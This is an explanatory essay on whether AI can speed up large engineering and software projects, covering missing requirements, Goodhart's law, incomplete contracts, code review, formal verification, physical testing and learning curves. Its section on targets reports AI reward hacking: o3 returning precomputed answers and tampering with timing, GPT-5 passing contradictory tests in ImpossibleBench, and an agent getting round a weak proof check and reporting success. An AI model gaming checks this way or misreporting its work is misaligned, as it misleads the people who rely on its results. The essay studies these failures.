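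Part of the essential work of building software is finding out what particular people want and how the system must fit their laws, customs and existing software. Brooks calls much of this complexity arbitrary, since different people designed the things that the program has to fit. An AI can't derive these requirements from first principles, as it might derive the forces on a beam, so it has to get them from those people or their records. For the same reason, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right.

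### Errors in spacecraft software

Spacecraft are a good test of whether careful people can fully specify a system in advance, because their builders have strong reasons to try. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied errors that engineers found while testing the software of two probes, Voyager and Galileo. According to a 2017 summary of her 1993 paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, she classed 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

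Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the process that made the mistake likely. In about half of the safety-related errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the program had the right function but performed it incorrectly. The main human cause of these and most other faults was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Less dangerous errors came more often from the design stage. When parts of the system didn't fit together, the cause was overwhelmingly poor communication between teams rather than within them. Lutz recommended that teams with separate responsibilities keep communicating with each other.

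Later missions had similar trouble. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) examined 463 problem reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers resolved 218 of them by changing the flight software, and 46 of those changes, or 21%, supplied a missing or incomplete requirement. On seven spacecraft already in flight, 11 of 44 critical software problems also involved missing or incomplete requirements. Four of the 11 arose from failed or worn hardware, such as a damaged solar array that would not unfold properly. The other seven came from unusual events. In one, a burst of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, which then had difficulty determining its position.

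Some of the reports came from people who misunderstood software that was working as specified. One tester expected a unit that was switched off to ignore commands, but it stored them and carried them out when it restarted. The designers had a good reason for this, but Lutz and Mikulski still treat such surprises as warnings, because the same behavior may confuse the people flying the mission.

NASA (2013) describes a review in which most of 130 root causes came from poor understanding of a function or interface rather than from coding errors. NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious aerospace software failures and attributed 40% to missing code, either because a requirement was missing or because the software couldn't handle an unexpected situation.

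These percentages measure different things, and deciding what counts as a missing requirement takes judgment, because after almost any failure one can say that the specification should have ruled it out. The two studies by Lutz also cover dangerous or critical problems to differing degrees, and such problems are not representative of all mistakes. Still, the counts from the later missions limit the objection somewhat. Between a fifth and a quarter of the software changes supplied something missing from the requirements, and most of the remaining repairs were ordinary corrections, which AI might make much faster. An AI that checked every assumption about timing or hardware could also have caught some of the omissions, though it would have been less likely to foresee the debris.

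### When the target replaces the aim

A manager who can't specify everything often picks one thing to measure. Suppose a hospital wants to reduce the harm that emergency patients suffer from waiting, and sets a target that 95% of them see a doctor within four hours. In one four-hour period, 90 patients with minor injuries each need 20 minutes of a doctor's time, and ten seriously ill patients each need three hours. That is 60 hours in total, but the doctors on duty have only 45.

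Treating the seriously ill first takes the doctors 30 hours. The remaining 15 hours are enough for 45 minor injuries, so the hospital treats 55% of its patients in time. If the doctors treat the minor injuries first, they finish all 90 in 30 hours and have time for five of the seriously ill, so the hospital treats exactly 95% in time. Suppose that missing the deadline does 100 units of harm to a seriously ill patient and one unit to anybody else. Treating the seriously ill first then results in 45 units of harm, and meeting the target results in 500.

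The target can help. If the hospital hired enough doctors for 60 hours of work, it would treat everybody in time, which would raise the percentage and reduce the harm. But when somebody pursues the percentage as hard as possible with limited means, it no longer tracks the harm. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975, and people now call the general pattern Goodhart's law. England's health service had a real four-hour target for emergency departments. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in ambulances outside because the clock started only when they came in.

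One remedy is to reward the measurable part of a job less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which a teacher works on both test scores and creative problem-solving, but only test scores are easy to measure. Linking pay to scores draws effort away from problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce a better education. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. A company that rewards an AI builder for speed alone could expect it to neglect the qualities the company doesn't measure.

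AI systems can pursue a measure aggressively because their training largely reinforces whatever scored well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an early example in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a few targets that gave points and never finished the race.

More capable systems have done similar things more ingeniously. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. Its code found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR found cheating in about 30% of attempts on a set of research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% on a broader set. In June 2026, METR also described GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, meeting a test but not its intent.

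*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour more directly. It altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by disobeying the instructions. GPT-5 passed on more than half of the altered software repairs. Telling models to stop and report a faulty test reduced the cheating considerably, so a better specification helped.

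The o3 case also shows that a model can have the relevant information and still game the test. When METR asked whether such a solution was what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time. Training therefore has to make a system act on people's wishes as well as identify them. All these tests were small enough for researchers to discover the trick by reading the code. In a project with a million lines, the same trick would be easier to miss.

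### Contracts that leave things out

People were building large things long before anybody could specify them fully. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop, or expects the buyer to pay for rotten peas, though the agreement states neither condition. They use the example to introduce what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies what each side must do in every possible circumstance.

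Such contracts are almost never feasible. If 20 yes-or-no conditions could affect a project, they can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A lawyer who spent one minute on each combination would need about nine working years. An AI could write all the clauses quickly, but the client would still have to decide whether she agreed with them. Some clauses would also be useless, because no court could check whether their conditions had occurred.

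Institutions deal with this difficulty partly by supplying terms that a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When somebody puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. The person walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. Custom and law have in effect added a term to her contract.

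They suggest that an AI should be able to consult a community's laws and norms, as the worker does, because they think giving it a fixed list of values is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right thing to do about the vase depends on the circumstances. Breaking it may be fine if the boxes contain equipment for dying patients, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. Consulting norms has become much easier since 2018 because language models learn about many customs from text. But the worker also had wages and a reputation to lose. An AI has neither of its own, so the penalties would have to fall on the company that runs it, and the company would need a way to use them to improve the AI's behaviour.

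Contracts can also leave decisions for later. The two sides may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or agree that a court or an independent expert will settle what the contract doesn't cover. Or they can decide who will have control. In the economic models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, the joint profit is largest when the asset belongs to the person who makes the most important decisions that the contract doesn't specify. For example, if a power station's profit depends most on careful upkeep and nobody can define "careful" exactly, the operator should probably own the station.

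Each of these arrangements has drawbacks, and AI would reduce some more than others. Suppose replacing a contractor halfway through a project would cost the client $150 million. The contractor could then demand nearly that much for a change that costs it only $50 million. AI can draft the new contract in minutes, but that doesn't weaken the contractor's bargaining position. AI would help more by predicting, before the client signs, which changes it is likely to want.

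Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. If an AI writes a 10,000-page specification and a committee approves it based on a summary, the committee has kept only formal authority. When an AI fills in missing details faster than people can read them, people still don't know whether those details are what they wanted.

### Asking, prototyping and revising

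The best reply to the objection is that people also start from rough specifications and adjust them as they go. Brooks himself recommends this. He thinks nobody can completely specify a modern software product before trying some versions of it, and he wants developers to show clients early prototypes that do the main tasks and ignore the rare ones. He also advises starting with a program that runs but does almost nothing, then adding one function at a time, so that there is always something to try.

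People can also adjust their wishes to what is available. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies refused to use standard payroll programs because they thought their own requirements were too special. By the 1980s they bought such programs readily, though according to Brooks neither the programs nor the requirements had changed much. A customised program for $250,000 had seemed affordable next to a $2 million computer, but not next to a $50,000 one. If AI makes custom software cheap, companies may go back to asking for exactly what they want, which would increase the work of specifying it.

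Drexler's idea of clarifying a client's aims in conversation would speed up this cycle. In *The Platform*, he adds that the conversation could include gestures, images, virtual reality and interactive models as well as words, and that the client's goals might change along the way. A person who can't describe the kitchen she wants may notice within seconds of seeing a virtual version that the oven door blocks the way.

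How much AI can speed up a project depends partly on how long users need to try each prototype. Suppose each prototype takes four weeks to build and users need a week to try it. Six rounds then take 30 weeks. If AI builds each prototype instantly, six rounds still take six weeks, so faster building alone can't make the project more than five times faster. Better first guesses would reduce the number of rounds, and different groups could test several versions at once. An AI could also imitate the users and discard bad designs before any person saw them. That would work worst for the users whose tacit knowledge the project most needs, because their reactions are the hardest to predict.

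### A web service and a dam

Revision works very well for a web service. Suppose a company's website takes a million medical appointment bookings a day, and a new version mishandles one in 10,000, perhaps because nobody thought of patients with two surnames. If the company gives the new version to 1% of its users, that version will process 10,000 bookings a day and mishandle about one. The chance of at least one case within a week is about 99.9%. By then about seven patients will have had a bad booking, compared with 700 if everybody had used the new version. The company can restore the old version in minutes, and an AI could write the correction the same day.

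The company still has to notice the problem, and it may not if it tracks only the number of completed bookings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention research suggesting that a social network that maximises clicks today may lose its users' interest later, which a week's trial would not reveal. Some mistakes can't be reversed. If the new version publishes patients' records, restoring the old version doesn't make them private again. Other companies may also have built programs that depend on the site's interface, so each later change affects people who never agreed to it. For most features, though, a rough specification and quick correction are good enough, and AI would probably speed up this work a great deal.

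A dam's design is easy to change only until construction starts. Before then, an AI could design hundreds of versions, simulate floods for each, and show villagers where the water would reach. It could also ask every farmer in the valley about springs and old landslides, which no survey team would have time to do. This would reveal many unstated wishes and much local knowledge in time to change the design. It would not settle the vote between the farmers, the fishing towns and the villagers. The AI might find a compromise that they prefer to all three original options, but they would have to trust the AI and one another enough to accept it.

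A missing requirement can be disastrous once a structure is built. The Vajont Dam in Italy, finished around 1960, was among the tallest in the world. As the reservoir filled, the mountainside above it began to creep, and the engineers tried to control the movement by raising and lowering the water. In October 1963 the slope collapsed into the reservoir and pushed a huge wave over the dam, killing about 2,000 people in the valley. The dam was sound and survived almost undamaged, but a specification for the dam alone included too little about the mountain. An AI with enough measurements of the rock might have predicted the collapse, but someone would first have had to drill into the mountain to collect them.

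The operating rules of a dam are easier to change than its structure. Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona began holding back the Colorado River in 1963, and the sandbanks downstream slowly washed away because the reservoir trapped the sediment that used to replenish them. In 1996 the operators began to release artificial floods to rebuild the banks, which meant generating less electricity because some of the water bypassed the turbines. Spacecraft engineers similarly rely on software changes, because software is often the only thing they can change after launch. But Glen Canyon also releases cold water from deep in the reservoir, which harms native fish, and fixing that would require new construction as well as new rules.

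Designers can also pay to keep a choice open. Suppose foundations strong enough for a higher dam cost an extra $50 million now, while strengthening them later would cost $400 million. Ignoring interest, the stronger foundations are worth buying if the chance of needing them is more than one in eight. Sudan's Roseires Dam, completed in 1966, was designed so that it could be made higher, and Sudan finished raising it 47 years later, in 2013. AI could find many more places where a little extra spending would make a later change affordable, but it would still need a rough idea of what people might want decades later.

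## Checking the work and getting it into use

Most software is about as easy to correct as the booking website, and AI has advanced further in programming than in other kinds of engineering. If AI speeds up the delivery of large systems in any field, it should do so first in software.

A change to a program goes through several steps before anyone benefits from it. A developer or an agent edits files, saves the edits as a commit, and bundles one or more commits into a pull request, a proposal for colleagues to accept. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the code, requests corrections and merges it into the shared version, where it has to work alongside everyone else's changes. Later, someone packages many merged changes as a numbered release, which customers still have to install and find worth using.

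### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains after each step, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the effects five to seven months after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for interactive agents that write and edit code alongside the developer.

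| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding agents that work unsupervised brought the total gain to 180% for commits and 30% for releases. Lines of code exaggerate the early gains because agents tend to write longer code for the same job, but this doesn't explain why releases rose less than commits. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would inflate the measured gain. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the interactive agents did. However, counting releases could understate the gain, since a release may contain more than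 it used to.

In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor x and human effort stays the same, a simple form of the model makes this stage's output grow by the factor

y = (θ/x³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly a stage initially responds to more input. The cube follows from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With an elasticity of zero, as in Amdahl's law, it would be no substitute at all. A θ of 0.75 fits the autocomplete data best. With that value, 228% more lines of code lead to about 9% more releases five stages later. Unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%.

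Agents have done better than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If the model is roughly right, writing code even faster would achieve almost nothing, and further gains would have to come from review and release. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and other models could fit six numbers equally well.

Getting people to use the software is harder still. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves.

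### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

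To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. That is discouraging for engineering at scale, because large systems that many people depend on tend to be old.

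The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. An overload like this can cause long delays even before reviewers run out of time. Suppose changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes a reviewer can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle ten a day and receives eight finishes each one half a day after it arrives, on average. If she receives 9.5, the average rises to two days, so 19% more work quadruples the delay. Above ten, the queue keeps growing.

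The company avoided much of this by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author.

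Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. This is encouraging for AI review, but a company undoes only the mistakes that somebody notices, and fewer people were checking the changes. The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, so they can't rule out a slow decline.

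The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grew over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, though they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, jumped after a better model came out. If better models are the main cause, other firms can get the same gain as soon as they buy access, but each firm will need months of practice if the main cause is experience with the tools.

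### What reviewers turn away

Human review would matter less if automated tests caught every important problem. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, judged 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software with automated tests for the solutions.

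Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were verbose or broke the project's conventions, some damaged other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem.

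The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after the first review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The human solutions averaged only about 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about large changes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns of the opposite error, in which tests written for one solution may reject other valid ones. Tests are most reliable where an older program defines the right behaviour, as in the Bun port, and least reliable where an agent has learned to game them.

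In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that can't be graded automatically. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

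The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers with code to reproduce the results. The authors rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

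AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that Kirgis and colleagues later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

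The study covers only two questions. Its authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. An OpenAI model failed in similar ways when given one of the same tasks. The equivalent failure in a large engineering project would be a subsystem that works as described but isn't worth installing.

### Proving that a program is correct

Tests can't cover every case. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Formal verification covers every input with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Drexler expects AI to write this proof along with the code. A program called a proof checker then checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof if the checker is sound.

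Writing the proofs used to take too much work for almost everyone. The core of the seL4 operating system had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). Re-verifying it after a later addition took about another person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), which also cites evidence suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. A statement ten times as long would then need a proof about a hundred times as long.

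AI has greatly reduced the human labour of verifying software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system core of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Even if both worked on it every day, that is little more than half a person-year, or about 27 times less work per line than seL4 took. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a 20- to 40-fold reduction for a collection of security software. The comparison with seL4 is rough because the two proofs cover different properties. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts who planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

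In *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), one researcher directed agents that wrote a small JavaScript engine in four weeks, with about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof. Ebner notes that a proof this long would be impractical for people to write but is feasible for agents. The proofs are not yet public, so outsiders can't check them. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that wrote both specifications and proofs with almost no human involvement. They proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

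Formal verification is still uncommon in commercial software. As recently as May, Yao (2026) gave cost as the reason in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. Some companies do use it. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, lists a verified privacy tool at Amazon's cloud business and ongoing work on Microsoft's main cryptographic library.

A program can meet its specification and still be useless. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes similar errors in practice, including a routine for deriving encryption keys that had elements in the wrong order and still passed every proof. In another case, an agent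 got around a weak check and reported success.

Some useful properties are also hard to include in a theorem. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may display but doesn't require it to display anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to run the system to see that it responds. Their proof doesn't rule out leaks of data between programs either. Ebner's theorem rules out crashes but not wrong answers.

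Every proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and software underneath. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the processor they were using. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes fed random inputs to a verified compression program and found a memory error in the supporting software, which the proof didn't cover.

Formal verification therefore moves human checking from the code to the specification and the assumptions, which can save a lot of reading when the specification is short. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that machine-checked proof will become essential to productivity, because AI produces work faster than people can come to trust it by other means. The claim is most plausible for operating systems, cryptography and chips, where engineers can state the requirements exactly.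 A change that makes a checkout page less confusing has no specification that a proof checker could use.

### Whether AI reviewers can clear the queue

Code review may be slow only because firms automated code writing first. The company that He and colleagues studied expanded AI review to most of its pull requests in about a year without a visible rise in mistakes. Many of the maintainers' objections in METR's study concerned conventions that an AI reviewer could learn. A firm can also add AI reviewers within minutes by copying them.

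AI reviewers may share blind spots, as copies of one model do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. When only the AI reviewers raised a point, it was correct 81.8% of the time, but three of them together made only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI reviews at a conference, in which 53.9% of respondents found the reviews useful and 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Code is easier to test than a scientific argument, so AI may do better at reviewing code.

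People also review work because somebody has to answer for the result. A hospital that buys scheduling software wants a supplier it can hold to account if patients miss their operations. This needn't create a backlog of reviews, though. A chief engineer can sign off a bridge without repeating every calculation, because she trusts the procedures and checks a sample. If firms treat AI-written code the same way, the number of human decisions will depend much more on how many products they launch and how serious the risks are than on how many changes the agents make.

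AI reviewers will therefore probably clear much of the backlog of routine changes whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. People will likely remain the bottleneck for longer in deciding what is worth building and in approving systems whose failures could do lasting harm.

Better data from firms that let AI approve most changes could test whether human review is the main thing holding back delivery. If it is, releases at those firms should start to catch up with commits. If they don't, the main constraint is probably something else, such as choosing what to build or winning customers' attention. Researchers could also plant faults in code, including features that work but aren't what the customer asked for, and see which ones people catch after several different AI models have missed them.

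A randomised trial would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign changes to review by AI alone or by both AI and people, then count the serious faults in each group. If 1.5% of the changes reviewed only by AI had a serious fault, compared with 1% of those also reviewed by people, the trial would need about 7,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough changes in under three months. It would have to follow them for much longer, because some faults stay hidden until a rare input or a later change exposes them.

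## Testing, production and permission in the physical world

A company can test a change to its booking website overnight and undo it in the morning, whereas an engineer who changes the alloy in a turbine blade has to cast the blade, run it hot for long enough to see whether it cracks, make thousands more to the same quality and persuade a regulator to accept them. AI agents could do most of the paperwork at each stage, but the work also requires furnaces, test rigs, months of waiting and other people's agreement.

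### What simulation can replace

Engineers have been replacing physical tests with calculations for decades. By an often-quoted count, Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Known equations describe how air flows over a wing, and earlier tunnel tests had shown engineers where they could trust a computer's approximations.

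AI makes simulations much quicker to set up. *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents in which a chief engineer directs specialists in aerodynamics, structures, noise and optimisation. Working on a drone wing, the agents simulated more than 400 configurations without a failed run or any human help, and cut the setup time from weeks to hours. But a run counted as successful if the simulation finished, which does not show that the wing would fly. The agents needed no new wind-tunnel tests because they could rely on earlier ones. They compared standard wing profiles of a kind that engineers have studied since the 1930s, and predicted the noise with a formula fitted to wind-tunnel measurements from the 1980s.

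Fatigue is harder to simulate. A metal part can crack after thousands of loads, each far too small to break it, and the crack usually starts at a tiny flaw or a sharp corner. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. In 1953 tests, a section of the Comet's cabin had survived about 16,000 pressurisations before cracking at the corner of a window, which seemed to leave a wide margin. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to about twice its working pressure to test its strength, which stretched the metal at the weakest points and made it unusually resistant to fatigue. Investigators later pressurised a complete Comet repeatedly in a water tank until the cabin burst, after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. A modern program would find the high stresses around the cabin's openings in minutes, but predicting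 that three aircraft of one design would last 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights would be much harder.

Engineers can shorten a fatigue test by increasing the load. For many metals, the number of cycles to failure is roughly proportional to S^(−m), where S is the stress and m depends on the material. If m is 5, raising the stress by 20% divides the life by about 2.5, so a 30-month test takes about 12 months. But too much stress may cause a kind of damage that never occurs in service.

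New materials need slow tests too. Hot metal under load stretches gradually, and a common rule of thumb lets engineers predict its life up to about three times the length of their longest test. A boiler part meant to last 30 years would need about ten years of test data, which a newly invented alloy doesn't have.

Simulation can miss rare faults because engineers simulate only what they have thought of. Boeing estimated that the 787's lithium-ion batteries would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two did so within two weeks, when the fleet had flown less than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events by then would have been at most about one in 20,000. Boeing's analysis had assumed that only overcharging could start a battery fire, but investigators of the first case blamed a short circuit inside one cell, which led the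 others to fail. A faster simulation built on the same assumption would have produced the same error.

An AI may be unable to fill such gaps by generating its own data. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that people who lack enough simulations could train another narrow system to help. Yudkowsky replied that this fails where real tests are expensive, simulation would take too much computation and there are too few examples to learn from, because the second system would need the same missing examples. He also said that the last 0.1% of driving conditions had proved unexpectedly hard for driverless cars.

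This is a strong argument about systems that learn mainly from examples. But he was discussing AI at a given level of technology, and a generally capable AI could get more out of each test by working from known physics and choosing the experiment that best separates two explanations. It would still have to run that experiment whenever known physics allows both. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, similarly hold that engineering use requires validation, a measure of the uncertainty and monitoring in service as well as accurate predictions. One of them, Américo Scotti, asks who will supply the knowledge for AI in the long run. If firms stop testing because models trained on old tests seem good enough, they will have little new data when they try something unfamiliar.

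The usual answer to slow tests is to run many at once. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of 1,000 temperature settings is the highest that a seal can survive, and each test takes a month. If she tests the middle of the remaining range each time, she needs ten tests and ten months. With nine rigs, she can cut the range to a tenth every month and finish in three months, after 27 tests. With 999 rigs, she finishes in one month. Buying more rigs can therefore save her nine months, but she can't finish faster than a single test takes. More rigs also help with faults that strike at random, but they help much less with faults that come with age, such as those in the network links that wear out in their third year, because these faults take time to appear.

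### Engineering on paper

AI has improved quickly at engineering design, the step before physical testing. Older engineering benchmarks have become too easy for the best agents. In Frontier-Eng, a set of 47 optimisation problems, the best agent beats the baseline design on 97.9% of tasks. In *PLE* ("Physical-Engineering's Last Exam"), Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled 85 harder jobs of the kind that clients pay for, in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering.

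Each job comes with an average of about 60 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date. The agent has to work out which documents apply and then deliver drawings, calculations or reports. In one job, it must route cable trays, power lines, cooling pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets, keeping the routes short. The routing scores zero if anything collides or a row of cabinets goes unserved. The best of 14 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 50.6% on average, taking about an hour and costing about $17 per job.

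For most of the design jobs, the score is

s = 0.4p + 0.6 × G × O

where p is the share of constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if it meets all the hard constraints, which concern safety and feasibility, and 0 if it misses any. O measures quality on a scale from 0, for a plain design that complies, to 1, for the lowest cost that any compliant design could have. A design that meets 91% of its constraints but has an undersized beam scores 0.36. One that meets them all and gets halfway to the best possible cost scores 0.7.

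Claude Opus 5.5's designs met 91% of their constraints on average, but because errors compound, only 41.3% of the designs met every hard constraint. If a design had 30 constraints and each failed independently 9% of the time, only about 6% of designs would meet them all. The actual figure is higher partly because only some constraints are hard, and probably also because mistakes cluster in the same designs. A reviewer would still have to send back nearly six designs in ten.

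The overall score doesn't mean that AI can do half of an engineer's work. For nearly half of the jobs, Han and colleagues kept raising the difficulty until an earlier Claude model no longer did well, so the jobs are harder for AI than a random sample would be. Scores are also rising fast. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.2%, and its newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2%. Design is limited by intelligence, particularly the ability to keep every requirement in view at once, and that limit may not last much longer. But the graders check documents, calculations and computer models, so an agent with a perfect score could still have based a foundation design on poor soil samples.

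### Learning by making things

A factory's first units usually cost far more than its later ones. Engineers describe the learning curve with the formula

cost = a × N^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and N is the total number made so far. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. When the first unit costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the 1,000th about $108,000. Every further fall of 20% requires as many new units as the company has made in its whole history, so at constant output each fall takes twice as long as the one before.

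AI could lower a by getting the first design right. It could also raise b by learning more from each unit, for example by inspecting every weld instead of one in fifty, but N increases only as more units are produced.

Solar modules are the best-known success. Between 1976 and 2019 their price fell from about $106 to $0.38 per watt, according to Our World in Data, while the total capacity ever installed grew about two-million-fold. Capacity doubled 21 times, and the price fell by an average of about 24% with each doubling. Manufacturers achieved so many doublings partly because panels are small. A gigawatt of capacity takes 2.5 million 400-watt panels, or one large nuclear reactor. A panel maker can try a new process on a small batch and throw the batch away if it fails.

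The formula describes how cost falls as production grows, but it doesn't establish that production causes the fall. Economists have argued about this mostly with evidence from the Second World War, when 16 American shipyards built 2,580 cargo ships to one standard design, the Liberty ship. At the Calship yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days. The last of its 336 ships took 475,000 hours and 48 days. Labour per ship fell by about 14% each time the total number built doubled. Many economists treated such figures as nearly pure evidence of learning, because the product didn't seem to change.

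Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the archives and found other causes. Calship started its first ships while workers were still building the yard. The government then kept paying for bigger cranes, more welding equipment and larger areas for assembling sections in advance, eventually approving three times its original commitments. Because investment rose along with the number of ships, earlier studies that lacked data on investment had credited its effect to experience.

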